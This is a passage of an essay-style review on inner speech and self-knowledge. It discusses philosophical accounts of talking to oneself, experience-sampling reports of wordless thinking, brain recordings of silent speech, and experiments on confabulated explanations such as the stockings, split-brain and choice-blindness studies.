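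Wilkinson argues that a speaker differs from even a very well-informed observer. In one of his examples, a man means to make Irish Breakfast tea but absent-mindedly spoons Darjeeling into the pot. A neighbour watching through a telescope would reasonably conclude that he is making Darjeeling. The man himself would not draw that conclusion from what his hands were doing. If he notices the mistake, he decides whether to correct it or have Darjeeling after all, while the neighbour can only wait to find out. Wilkinson thinks that, in the same way, someone answering an opponent in a debate doesn't have to hear her own words to know that she has made an assertion.

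Wilkinson then has to explain how one gets from knowing that one has asserted something to knowing that one believes it. He says that a speaker need not know her belief beforehand. To make an assertion, she only has to intend to inform, which a child can do before she has any concept of belief. Social norms make assertion a way of expressing belief. He holds that if the manager's silent assertion is sincere and well put, it already shows that she knows what she believes, and she does not need to infer anything from it.

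This is less damaging to Carruthers than it may appear. Wilkinson objects that interpretivists treat self-knowledge as an explicitly self-directed activity, which would constantly interrupt people's lives. But Carruthers says that self-interpretation is fast and almost never conscious, so a debater whose mind worked that way would also feel that she simply knew what she was saying. The tea example shows that it is up to the man whether he changes his mind, but not how he knows that he has changed it.

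Insincerity raises a further problem. Wilkinson grants that people can discover that they have been insincere, or have expressed themselves badly, only by interpreting themselves. *When Inner Speech Misleads* (2018) also accepts that inner speech can present people with mental states they do not have. The nervous passenger may know that she is asserting that the plane is safe but not know whether she believes it. To find out, she would have to notice her grip on the armrest, as an observer would. Wilkinson thinks such cases are rare, and he may be right, but they are the cases in which a person most needs to know whether a silent sentence was a judgement.

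Some philosophers doubt that inner speech is an action. If they are right, that would undermine both Roessler and Wilkinson. Gregory, in *Introduction to the Symposium on Inner Speech*, reports another argument for this doubt from Munroe, who claims that people can neither plan their inner speech in advance nor guide it while they produce it. Roessler has a partial answer, since he thinks that words which come to someone unbidden can still be part of an activity even though no prior intention started it. This answers the point about planning but not the one about guidance. If people don't guide their inner speech, it is hard to see how they could know about it through their intentions.

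Bar-On and Ochs avoid this difficulty by not relying on intentions. They suggest that people know their thoughts by giving direct voice to them. Someone who says "I would love a cup of tea", "A cup of tea would be nice" or "Oh for some tea!" expresses her desire in each case, although only the first sentence mentions her. She doesn't observe herself or infer anything. If she said "I am upset at my mother" at the end of a therapy session, after working it out from the evidence, she would be reporting a state instead of voicing it. Bar-On and Ochs think that people can also speak their minds silently, and that people who do so know the mental state itself, not just that they are saying something.

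This describes the ordinary case well, but Bar-On and Ochs leave the main task to later work, which is to explain why voicing a state should amount to knowing about it. A groan voices pain, but groaning is not a way of knowing that one is in pain. Their distinction also does little to resolve the manager's uncertainty. She was judging that Colin took the money if she was speaking her mind but not if she was rehearsing, and she would still need some way to tell which she had been doing.

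### Why people tell themselves things

It is unclear why the manager would tell herself that Colin was guilty if she already knew she thought so, or how she could have meant to say it if she did not know. *Why Do We Talk To Ourselves?* (Deamer, 2020) presents this puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true.

1. People talk to themselves.
2. They know their own communicative intentions, which are roughly what they mean to get across.
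3. What they say to themselves informs them about those intentions.

The puzzle comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's popular account of communication, in which a speaker gives a hearer information about the speaker's own mind. The hearer must lack this information beforehand, and nobody can both have it and lack it. Since people plainly talk to themselves, one of the other two claims seems to be false.

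Geurts (2017), in *Making Sense of Self Talk*, gives up the third. He points out how strange it is to suppose that someone who silently says "Well done!" is informing himself that he did a good job. He also rejects the suggestion that one part of the mind is informing another, because people, not parts of their minds, ask questions and give orders. He argues that people speak mainly to create commitments, which they can make to themselves as well as to others. A boy whose mother has told him not to touch the toaster may later stop himself by saying "Don't touch the toaster!" Geurts also mentions Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language and signed "quiet" to herself as she crept towards a forbidden part of the yard. It seems more natural to describe this as self-control than as informing herself about her own mind.

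A statement can create a commitment too. Someone who says "It snowed in April" commits herself to acting on that premise, for instance when she books a holiday. By silently saying that Colin took the money, the manager would commit herself to treating him as guilty, perhaps by keeping him away from the till. This resembles Frankish's view that a judgement is a commitment to use a sentence as a premise. Geurts also says his theory allows that telling oneself something may be a way of coming to believe it, though he does not argue that it is. If it sometimes is, the manager could make up her mind by saying the sentence, as the vehicle view requires, and not merely report a judgement she had already made.

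Geurts separates talking to oneself from imagining talk, and borrows an example from Gregory. A politician imagines giving a speech in which she complains that the local roads are bad, and then tells herself to remember to address the audience directly. She is speaking to herself only in the second case. The distinction clarifies how judging differs from rehearsing, because only a judgement would commit the manager to anything. But it does not explain how she knows whether she has committed herself.

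Deamer has two objections to Geurts. The first is that many silent remarks, such as "This meal is horrible," do not seem to commit anyone to much, and "What time do I need to pick up the kids?" looks more like an attempt to jog one's memory. The second is that it is unclear why people should need words to make commitments to themselves, when some purely mental event might do. Geurts can partly answer the second objection by pointing out that children learn to make commitments by talking to others and then carry the habit over to themselves, but this does not explain why adults should still need words.

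Deamer gives up the second claim instead. On this view, people are partly blind to their own minds and often do not know what they mean until they have said it. This would explain why commitments need words, since a person can hold herself to a commitment only if she knows she has made it. *When Inner Speech Misleads* suggests that people would put their thoughts into words silently because speaking aloud would reveal them to everyone nearby, which could be embarrassing or even dangerous.

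Deamer builds on Carruthers's interpretive theory but reaches a less extreme view. People notice when they have misspoken, so they must have some idea of what they were trying to say. And some self-talk, such as "Come on!", directly reveals a person's state of mind without their intending to communicate it. Deamer thinks speakers usually begin with only a vague sense of what they want to achieve, and can tell afterwards whether their words have achieved it. This seems the best explanation of how the manager could intend to tell herself something she did not yet know: she only had to intend to work out who took the money.

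Deamer concludes that conscious thinking in language may simply be speaking, aloud or silently, so that we can literally "think out loud". This is close to the vehicle view, which is surprising because Carruthers combines the interpretive theory with the expression view. But Deamer's conclusion does not follow from self-blindness. If the manager did not know what she thought until the words came, that could be because she had not yet made a judgement or because she had made an unconscious one.

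Jorba (2026), in *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?*, argues that we need not give up either claim. She describes a person who has a complete conscious thought without words, knows what it is, and then puts it into words. Jorba thinks this person gains a different way of knowing the thought. She compares this with feeling an emotion and then finding a name for it. The words also give the thought a particular vocabulary and sound, which allow it to have effects it could not have had before.

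Jorba doesn't think this always happens. Some thoughts never go into words, and others don't exist until the person says them to herself. So whether people know what they think before they say it depends on the occasion. She also uses wordless thoughts to criticise the interpretive theory. If people can think consciously without inner speech, it is implausible that they don't know what they are thinking. Carruthers can reply that they interpret other mental images, but this is harder to defend if a thought comes with no images either.

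Jorba's flexibility is attractive, and her third case, in which the words make up the thought, is the one the vehicle view describes. However, her solution does not quite preserve Deamer's third claim. In Jorba's example, the person already knows what she means to say and gains another way of knowing it. It is also hard to say what this new knowledge is. If the words make the thought more specific, the wordless thought was not fully the same thought. If they do not, the benefit may be mainly practical, because a sentence is easier to remember, repeat and question, though that would still be a good reason for people to talk to themselves.

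Putting a thought into words might also help a thinker know her attitude to it, though Jorba does not make this point. The manager could have had the idea of Colin at the till in mind for some time without taking a view on it. When she tries to express it, she has to choose between "Colin took the money" and "Colin might have taken the money". If she is only willing to say the second, she learns that she has not concluded that he is guilty. If she is willing to say the first, she still may not know whether she had already reached that conclusion or reached it only by choosing those words.

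## Sampled reports of thinking, and brain recordings that can check them

If a beeper had sounded on the bus as the sentence "Colin took the money" ran through the shop manager's head, she could have noted what was in her mind before she had time to reconstruct it. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades collecting such reports from people going about their ordinary lives. These reports are the most detailed evidence of how often people think in imaged sentences, though psychologists and philosophers disagree about how far to trust them.

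### A beep, a note and an interview

Hurlburt calls his method Descriptive Experience Sampling. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, describe roughly these steps.

1. A volunteer wears an earphone connected to a beeper, which sounds at random, typically six times on each sampling day.
2. At each beep she immediately notes down what she was experiencing in the last moment before it.
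3. Within a day, an investigator interviews her about each moment. They try to separate what she noticed from what she assumes must have been there.
4. She repeats the exercise on several more days, and her descriptions improve with practice.

The beep matters because people who have to choose when to introspect can influence what they find. In 1996 Carruthers invited readers to introspect just after having a complete thought, and said they would find that they think mostly in inner speech. Hurlburt and Akhter object that such a reader has to keep checking whether each thought is complete. The reader probably checks in words, which makes her more likely to notice words when she introspects.

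In *I Didn't Know My Mind Was So Strange Until I Started Listening*, the journalist Jaekl says he and Hurlburt discussed 54 moments in nine interviews, each lasting at least an hour. Jaekl felt that words came to mind without his actively putting them together, which fits the view that some inner speech is not an action.

### How often people talk to themselves

In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt published figures for 30 American students. They picked the students at random from large introductory psychology classes, making sure to cover different levels of psychological distress, and collected ten moments from each. Inner speech occurred in about a quarter of the moments. Unsymbolized thinking, which is definite thought without words or pictures, occurred in 22%. Mental pictures, feelings and a focus on a sensation were about as common, and one moment could include several of these.

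Individuals differ widely from these averages. Some students had unsymbolized thoughts in 80% of their sampled moments, while eight of the 30 had none. Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2016) report in *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand* that the frequency of inner speaking also varies from near zero to near 100%.

Ten moments are too few to show that someone never thinks without words. A student who thought without words at one moment in ten would still have about a 35% chance of reporting no wordless thoughts. But if all the students had shared the average rate, probably only two or three would have reported none. Much of the variation between students is therefore likely to be real.

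People's own estimates of their inner speech can be much higher than the sampled figures. Hurlburt and colleagues asked five volunteers in Berlin how much of the time they talked to themselves silently, and the answers averaged 72%. When the volunteers later carried beepers, they were talking to themselves at only 18% of the sampled moments.

Hurlburt and colleagues think that many people base their estimates of inner speech on the assumption that it is always going on. New volunteers often report inner speech on the first day, but later interviews suggest that they were having some other experience. *Pristine Inner Experience* reports that 16 students reading stories by Fitzgerald and Hemingway experienced an inner voice narrating the text in only about 3% of samples, though many theorists suppose that reading involves such a voice. The students experienced words of some kind in about a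 quarter of samples.

The gap may also have a simpler cause, which is that a silent sentence takes only a couple of seconds. Someone who said one to herself every half-minute might remember a day full of inner speech, yet she would be speaking silently at fewer than a tenth of random beeps. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough point out that scores on different questionnaires about inner speech can be only weakly related, perhaps because the questionnaires measure different aspects of it.

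Neither kind of figure shows how often people put their conclusions into words, because judgements are brief and a random beep will usually miss them. A person could be speaking silently 18% of the time and still form an imaged sentence for most of her conclusions. To find out, investigators would have to sample moments when people are reaching conclusions, perhaps by sounding the beeper while participants solve problems.

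### Thoughts without words

A volunteer whom Hurlburt and Akhter call Evelyn was watching a television advertisement for NetZero, an internet provider, when her beeper sounded. She reported that she had been wondering how much cheaper NetZero was than Cox Cable. When the interviewer asked whether she had thought this in words or pictures, she seemed helpless and could say only that she was just thinking it. She described the thought four or five times in different words, always with the same meaning. By contrast, volunteers who report inner speech soon become confident about the exact words.

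Replying to a critic in *Unsymbolized thinking is a clearly defined phenomenon*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) deny that people know only the topic of their thought during unsymbolized thinking. One volunteer, Abigail, was expecting a lift from her friend Julio and wondering whether he would drive his truck or his car that afternoon, not just thinking about his truck. She therefore knew more about her thought than she could have learned from Byrne's rule about the inner voice, and she had no inner voice to apply the rule to.

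If these reports are right, some conscious thoughts have no imaged sentence, which would refute the claim that people can think consciously about propositions only in words. The vehicle view could survive because it covers only *some* conscious judgements, but it would need a separate account of the wordless cases. In *The Linguistic Determination of Conscious Thought Contents*, Vicente and Jorba raise a related problem for theories that use sensory inner speech to explain what makes a conscious thought the thought it is. They argue that these theories do well with thoughts in words but struggle with unsymbolized ones.

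Few of the published examples are clearly judgements, however. Evelyn, Abigail and Benito were all wondering about something. Benito, for example, was watching two men carry a load of bricks and wondering whether they would drop it. Charlene was deciding which data to use in a statistics lecture. Dorothy came closest to a judgement when she was dragging her feet along a carpet and thinking, without words, something like "Pick up your feet—it sounds like an old lady". The examples are better evidence that people can wonder without words than that they can consciously reach conclusions without them.

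Hurlburt (2009), in *Unsymbolized Thinking, Sensory Awareness, and Mindreading*, says that trained volunteers almost never directly observe an attitude at the moment of the beep. New volunteers sometimes say they did, but under questioning they come to describe the attitude as background. Hurlburt considers this evidence for Carruthers's current view that people know their attitudes by interpretation. New volunteers do not take back their reports of unsymbolized thoughts in this way, but Hurlburt suggests that these thoughts may have some faint sensory aspect, in which case they would not threaten Carruthers's view.

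But wondering seems to be an attitude too. Either Evelyn directly observed that she was wondering, or she observed only the idea of NetZero being cheaper and had to work out her attitude to it. In the second case she was in the same position as the shop manager on the bus.

### Fast interpretation or interrupted speech

Carruthers accepts that people often think without words or images, but in 1996 he denied that such thoughts are conscious. He discussed Diane, who was looking at a box of breakfast cereal in a supermarket when the beeper sounded. She reported wondering wordlessly whether to buy it, thinking that she did not normally eat breakfast, so the cereal might go to waste, and considering the expense. Carruthers pointed out that anyone who knew Diane's habits and saw her looking at the price label could have guessed all this. He suggested that Diane had interpreted herself in the same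 way, too fast to notice, and mistaken the result for an observation. By 2009 he was saying that people might also base such interpretations on mental images.

Hurlburt and Akhter answer that the same suspicion would apply to reports of inner speech. They also point out that many volunteers believe wordless thought is impossible, and so find their own reports of it disturbing. Someone unknowingly making up a plausible account of her mind would hardly choose one she considered impossible. Diane could have said instead that she felt uneasy about the price.

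The first answer is fair, but the second does not address all of Carruthers's proposal, which does not require that volunteers make up the absence of words. Diane might look for words and pictures, correctly find none, and still come to believe through a fast interpretation that she was wondering about the price. She would then report a wordless thought and be as puzzled by it as these volunteers are. Her surprise is good evidence that she noticed no words, but it does not show how she knew what she was thinking.

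Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, accept the reports as accurate and explain the thoughts they describe as speech that the thinker has started and then abandoned. They rely on the idea that the brain predicts an action's results to check how the action is going. In speech, it makes predictions at several levels, including what the utterance will mean and how it will sound. If a speaker prepares a whole utterance and cancels it just before her mouth moves, both predictions become conscious and she has ordinary inner speech. If she cancels it before she has prepared the sounds, only the prediction about meaning becomes conscious, and she has a definite thought without words.

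In Levelt's model, this would mean stopping either at the message or after selecting words. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique leave both possibilities open. If she stops after selecting words, she is by Kompa's definition speaking silently without noticing any words, but there is still no imaged sentence. In *Grounding inner speech diversity in the dynamics of speech production-perception control*, Loevenbruck and Baciu (2026) build a similar idea into a revised version of Grandchamp and colleagues' model.

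Vicente and Martínez-Manrique rely mainly on how easily people can put unsymbolized thoughts into words. For Dorothy, "it sounds like an old lady" expressed her thought more accurately than "I sound like an old lady". One would expect an unfinished English sentence to match one English phrasing so closely, but it is unclear why a thought in Mentalese would. Their account, on which this kind of thinking begins with an intention to speak, also explains why people feel that they are *doing* it.

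The argument is suggestive but far from conclusive. Evelyn kept changing her wording, and Dorothy may have settled on hers only when she had to describe the thought. A thought can also be easy to express just because it is specific. If language supplies the structure of unsymbolized thoughts, one might expect speakers of different languages to have different ones, but Vicente and Martínez-Manrique acknowledge that there is no evidence of this yet.

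Both explanations could be true, because a person might have to interpret an unfinished sentence to know what she was thinking. But they suggest different tests. If volunteers infer their thoughts from their circumstances, other people who know those circumstances should be able to guess the thoughts fairly well. Investigators could describe a volunteer's surroundings, habits and recent experiences to someone else, and compare that person's guess with the volunteer's report.

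Diane's thoughts would be easy to guess. Evelyn's would be harder because the advertisement didn't mention Cox Cable, though a friend who knew she used that company might guess them. Dorothy reported that while thinking about her feet, she was also thinking that she should throw her dirty clothes on the pile. If volunteers often reported details that well-informed people could not guess, and later behaviour confirmed those details, Carruthers's explanation would look much weaker.

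The interrupted-speech account predicts that, during an unsymbolized thought, the brain prepares a message or selects words but doesn't prepare sounds. If it selects words, bilingual people might be able to tell which language the thought was closer to. But they might only be guessing from the language they had been speaking that day, so recordings would be a better test than further interviews.

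### Why careful interviews may not be enough

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more sceptical than either side. In 2007 he and Hurlburt published *Describing Inner Experience?*, in which they interview a volunteer together and argue about how much of what she says they should believe. A year later, in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, he argued that people make gross mistakes about their current experience even when they reflect on it at length. As one example, he notes that people who introspect carefully disagree about whether thinking involves any experience beyond imagery, and he suspects some of them are wrong about their own minds.

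The same disagreement divided psychologists a century ago. Researchers at Würzburg reported thoughts without images, but Edward Titchener at Cornell held that trained observers could always find at least a faint image if they looked hard enough. According to Hurlburt and Akhter, a later review of both laboratories' records found that the observers had mostly described the same experiences and the psychologists had disagreed about how to interpret them. This suggests that people's descriptions can be more reliable than the theories built on them.

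Sampling does not settle whether the thoughts were really wordless. The philosopher Charles Siewert describes walking to a restaurant's till and being struck by a complicated comparison between writing his book and becoming a parent. The thought took only a couple of moments, and he noticed no words. Another philosopher, William Robinson, thinks such experiences involve a few silent key words and perhaps some vague imagery. Hurlburt and Akhter think Robinson is probably influenced by the assumption that all thinking is in words. But they also say that it may be impossible to distinguish an extremely faint image from none, and that their method doesn't try to. So someone could still insist that Evelyn had a very faint sentence in mind.

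Interviewers can also influence what people report. Evelyn's interviewer asked "in words? Or not in words?" before Evelyn had suggested that her thought might be wordless. Hurlburt and Akhter admit that interviewers risk leading volunteers, and that Hurlburt and his colleagues have carried out most of the studies. Replication by unconnected researchers would help, but Schwitzgebel's deeper doubt would remain, because an interviewer has nothing independent to compare a report with. Brain recordings can provide such a comparison.

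### Scanning people while they talk to themselves

Hurlburt and colleagues tried to provide one with the five volunteers in Berlin. The volunteers first lay in a scanner and followed written instructions to imagine various things, including silently saying words such as "elephant". They then practised Descriptive Experience Sampling in everyday life for at least four days. Each returned for nine 25-minute sessions in the scanner with nothing in particular to do. A beeper sounded four times in each session, the volunteers made notes, and the interviews took place straight afterwards.

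This produced 180 sampled moments, of which 52 included inner speaking. Three researchers, working independently and without using the scans, agreed that inner speaking was the main experience in 20 moments and clearly absent in 85.

The researchers measured activity in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound, and in part of the left frontal lobe associated with producing speech. When the volunteers spoke silently on instruction, activity fell in the auditory area and rose in the frontal area. When they did so spontaneously, activity rose in the auditory area and did not clearly change in the frontal one. All five volunteers showed the reversal in the auditory area.

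These results give some support to the reports. The researchers sorted the moments by what the volunteers said about them, and brain activity differed between the two groups, which would be surprising if the volunteers were only guessing about when they had spoken silently. But the comparison averages many moments from only five people, so it cannot show whether any single report is true. The auditory area can also become active during silent lip-reading and some hallucinations of voices, so its activity is not specific to inner speech. The study also did not test unsymbolized thinking, which needs such a check more than inner speech does.

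The difference between spontaneous and instructed inner speech matters for other research too. Hurlburt and colleagues suggest that the frontal activity may partly reflect reading and following an instruction, though they accept that five people may have been too few to reveal such activity in spontaneous speech. Their result fits poorly with an earlier scanning study by Kühn and colleagues, which Vicente and Martínez-Manrique cite as evidence that inner speaking involves production areas, while the experience of *hearing* an inner voice involves comprehension areas.

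### Anticipating one's own silent speech

When people speak aloud, the areas that plan speech send a copy of the command, called an *efference copy*, to the areas that process sound. This copy lets the brain anticipate the speaker's own voice and respond to it less strongly. In *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech* (2017), Thomas Whitford and colleagues tested whether silent speech has a similar effect. They asked 42 healthy volunteers to say a syllable such as "ba" silently at the exact moment a syllable played through headphones. The brain's early response to the sound was weaker when it matched the silent syllable than when it did not.

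In 2025 Whitford and colleagues published a similar experiment in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. It included 55 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders who had recently heard voices, 44 with such disorders who had not, and 43 healthy people. The healthy people again responded less to a matching sound, but those who had recently heard voices responded more. Their brains may have failed to anticipate their silent speech correctly, which could help explain why some people mistake their inner speech for someone else's voice.

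The effect depends on *which* syllable the person silently said, so these experiments confirm that volunteers generally say what they report saying. However, the effect is an average over many trials in which volunteers produced single syllables on request. The Berlin scans give some reason to doubt that spontaneous inner speech quietens the auditory cortex in the same way.

Loevenbruck and Baciu mention recordings from electrodes inside the brain which show that motor planning comes before sensory prediction in both spoken and inner speech. This order fits the interrupted-speech account, but the recordings do not show that people have wordless thoughts when the process stops earlier.

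### Decoding silent words

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, computer models have had some success identifying simple silent utterances from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. Electrodes inside the brain can provide much more detail. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues published *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, a study of four people with severe paralysis who had tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The participants imagined saying sentences that the researchers gave them, and a computer turned their brain activity into text in real time. Its best accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words was 74%. Silent speech produced a similar but weaker pattern of activity to attempted speech.

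The researchers also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. When participants counted shapes on a screen, for example, the system could detect some of the numbers they were silently saying. It made substantial errors when decoding free inner speech.

This is a more direct check than the scans, because it can identify particular words at particular times. But decoding a silent word does not show that the person made a judgement. In the main task the researchers supplied the sentences, so a participant could imagine saying one without believing it. Even if a decoder recovered every word of the nervous airline passenger's sentence, we still wouldn't know whether she believed it.

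Decoding could still help to test the vehicle view if researchers recorded someone's brain activity while she worked out whether a shop was open and decided whether to go there. If they could reliably decode her decision well before her silent sentence began, the sentence probably expressed a conclusion she had already reached. If they could decode it only once the sentence was under way, the sentence might have been the judgement, or an unconscious judgement might have occurred at the same time. To tell these two possibilities apart, the researchers would have to change or block the sentence and see whether she decided differently.

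## Experiments that compare what people report with what moved them

Psychologists can change something that affects people's choices and then ask them to explain those choices. If people don't mention that influence, they may know their own minds less well than they think. Carruthers relies heavily on such experiments to support his theory that people know their own thoughts only by interpreting themselves.

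Most of these experiments ask people *why* they chose or concluded something, not *what* they concluded. Suppose someone asks the woman who went out for milk what she had concluded when she turned back. She recalls her silent sentence and says she had concluded that the shop was shut. If they ask why, she says that she had looked at her watch. She could be wrong about the reason, because the dark street may have influenced her more, and still be right about what she concluded. Carruthers's 1998 account of self-knowledge, on which people report a thought by recalling and repeating a sentence, covers only her first answer.

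### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known experiment comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review that argues that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. Interviewers in a shop showed 52 passers-by a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked why they had chosen a pair. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, and many looked worried that they had misunderstood the question.

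Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. Position doesn't always have the same effect. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people preferred items in the middle of a row. But the argument requires only that position had some effect the shoppers failed to report.

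A larger problem is that the effect shows up only when someone compares many people's choices. A shopper who picked the pair on the right may have liked the weave and silently said "These are the best". Position could have influenced her by making her examine that pair last, and she could still be right that she liked the weave. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that position may have been only one of several causes, and that some people may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that people could introspect only the process. That seems right about the stockings, though it leaves open how well people can introspect the process.

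Nisbett and Wilson have better evidence from an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how each detail had affected those judgements. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

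The readers' reports about their judgements of intelligence closely matched the true effects, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three judgements, the readers' reports had almost no relation to the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on shared ideas about what usually influences people. They propose that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

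This is a strong case against trusting people's explanations of such judgements, but Nisbett and Wilson don't extend it to the judgements themselves. They say people know what they are attending to and sensing, and know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. The stockings experiment depends on this, since the interviewers took each shopper's word for which pair she thought was best.

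One study in their review does test whether people know what they think, or at least what they used to think. George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on many issues, including whether to bus children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups. Each group included a student the researchers had prepared to argue against the others. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. They then mistakenly recalled having opposed it all along, though the researchers had warned that they would check the students' recollections.

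These students were wrong about *what* they had believed, and probably inferred it from their current opinion. But they were trying to recall an opinion from a week or more before, whereas Carruthers's early account claimed only that people can recall a silent sentence for a few moments.

### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech. It receives visual information from the right of the point where the person is looking, and the right half receives it from the left. After the operation, if an experimenter briefly flashes a picture to the left of that point, the half that controls speech doesn't receive it.

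In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. They asked him to point to related pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but when they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

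He gave this explanation readily and did not seem to be guessing. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes sense of whatever the person does. The case is good evidence that an inferred explanation can feel like introspection to the person who gives it. But P.S. was explaining why he had pointed to the shovel, so this is another report about causes.

A different test comes closer to what Carruthers needs. When experimenters flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, he stood up and began to leave. They asked where he was going, and he said to get a Coke. He was reporting a present intention, so if the report was false, he was wrong about what he intended and not only about why he had stood up.

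His report may have been true. He might have formed the intention to get a Coke once he found himself on his feet, and then reported it correctly. Even if he had no such intention, his mistake doesn't show that recalling a sentence is unreliable. The half of his brain that controls speech had no access to whatever made him stand up, so he had no sentence about it to recall. The case does show that people may report an intention just as confidently when they have nothing to recall. A person's confidence is therefore weak evidence that she is remembering a thought rather than inferring one. But this evidence comes from very few people, all of whom had had major brain surgery.

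### Swapped photographs

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that psychologists often cited Nisbett and Wilson but nobody was continuing their research. They offered *choice blindness* as a way to continue it. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the original experiment. In it, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

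People pointed out the swap at the time on only 13% of these occasions. Otherwise they usually gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Some cited details that only that face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices.

The participants seem to have been wrong about what they chose as well as why, but they had good reason to believe the photograph in front of them was the one they had pointed to a moment earlier, since photographs don't normally change places. People can also choose a face without using words. Someone who had silently said "The one with short hair" might have noticed at once that the woman in the photograph had long hair, but the experiment did not test this. It therefore provides little evidence about how well people recall their silent sentences.

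Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but for some choices a trained interviewer guided people through describing how they had chosen. With this help, people detected about 80% of the swaps, far more than in the original experiment. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right guidance. I think the result supports a more modest conclusion, because the interview also gave people a reason to go over the face they chose, and they may just have remembered it better. The result does show that failing to notice a swap doesn't reflect a fixed limit on what people can know about their choices.

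Other people may notice the swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with a computer in place of the card trick. In the first of its two experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer showed them the wrong one eight times. They mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, when they saw all the pairs on paper, they correctly picked out 84% of the swapped ones and made few false guesses. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened more for swapped photographs than for the ones they had chosen, even when they did not mention the swap.

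Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment, but they later identified between six and seven of the eight swaps on average. Nine of the ten thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Eight of them said they had made up reasons for choosing the photographs they were shown. So a fluent explanation of a choice someone never made doesn't prove that she believes she made it.

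The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like those in the 2005 study, and gave much weaker results. Its 23 participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not mentioned. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews after the original study had ruled out that people were just afraid to say something odd was going on. So some people probably miss the swaps, especially when the faces are unfamiliar and similar, but the 13% figure exaggerates how many.

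### Saying the words and explaining them

In 1980, the psychologist Anders Ericsson and the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon explained why people might report some thoughts well and others badly. Their model starts from short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to. Suppose someone works out 14 times 12 by silently saying "ten fourteens, a hundred and forty, and twenty-eight, a hundred and sixty-eight". An experimenter could ask her for three kinds of report.

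1. She could *say aloud* the words that are going through her head. They are already in short-term memory in a form she can speak, so this should change her thinking very little.
2. She could *describe* something she has in mind without words, such as an image of the sum written out in columns. She has to find words for it first, which takes time but need not change the steps she goes through.
3. She could *explain* why she split the twelve into ten and two. Unless she thought about this at the time, the reason is not in short-term memory. She has to work it out, perhaps from what she learned at school, and this introduces new thoughts.

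Ericsson and Simon also expected people to report their thoughts well just after a short task, while some of the words were still in memory, and to leave more out as time passed. On this model, the shoppers gave poor explanations because the interviewers had asked them for something the shoppers had never had in mind. They had no record of the position affecting them, so they constructed a plausible answer.

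In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies that compared people who talked during a task with people who did the same task silently. On average, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on accuracy (the correlation was −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who kept silent. Talking of any kind tended to make people slower.

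The model predicts this difference between the two results. Saying the words seems to leave the thinking much as it was, while explaining it adds something, which in this case was useful. This is probably the closest experiments have come to testing the idea behind Carruthers's early account, that people can report their silent sentences more or less as they are. If people had to reconstruct their inner speech before saying it, one might expect thinking aloud to disrupt a difficult task.

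But it doesn't test accuracy directly, because the 94 studies measured whether people solved the problems as well as before, not whether their words matched what they would have said silently. An average effect close to zero can also hide small effects in opposite directions. And someone who says "ten fourteens, a hundred and forty" aloud is thinking, not reporting that she has just thought it. To test such a report, researchers would need an independent record of the silent sentence. Brain recordings might eventually provide one, if researchers could reliably decode spontaneous inner speech from them. They could then ask the person what she had just said to herself and compare her answer with the decoded speech.

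Even an accurate report would not favour the vehicle view, since people could recall a sentence equally well if it only expressed their judgement. The model is about which contents people can report, not whether they reason in English words or in something else.

### Choosers who knew what mattered to them

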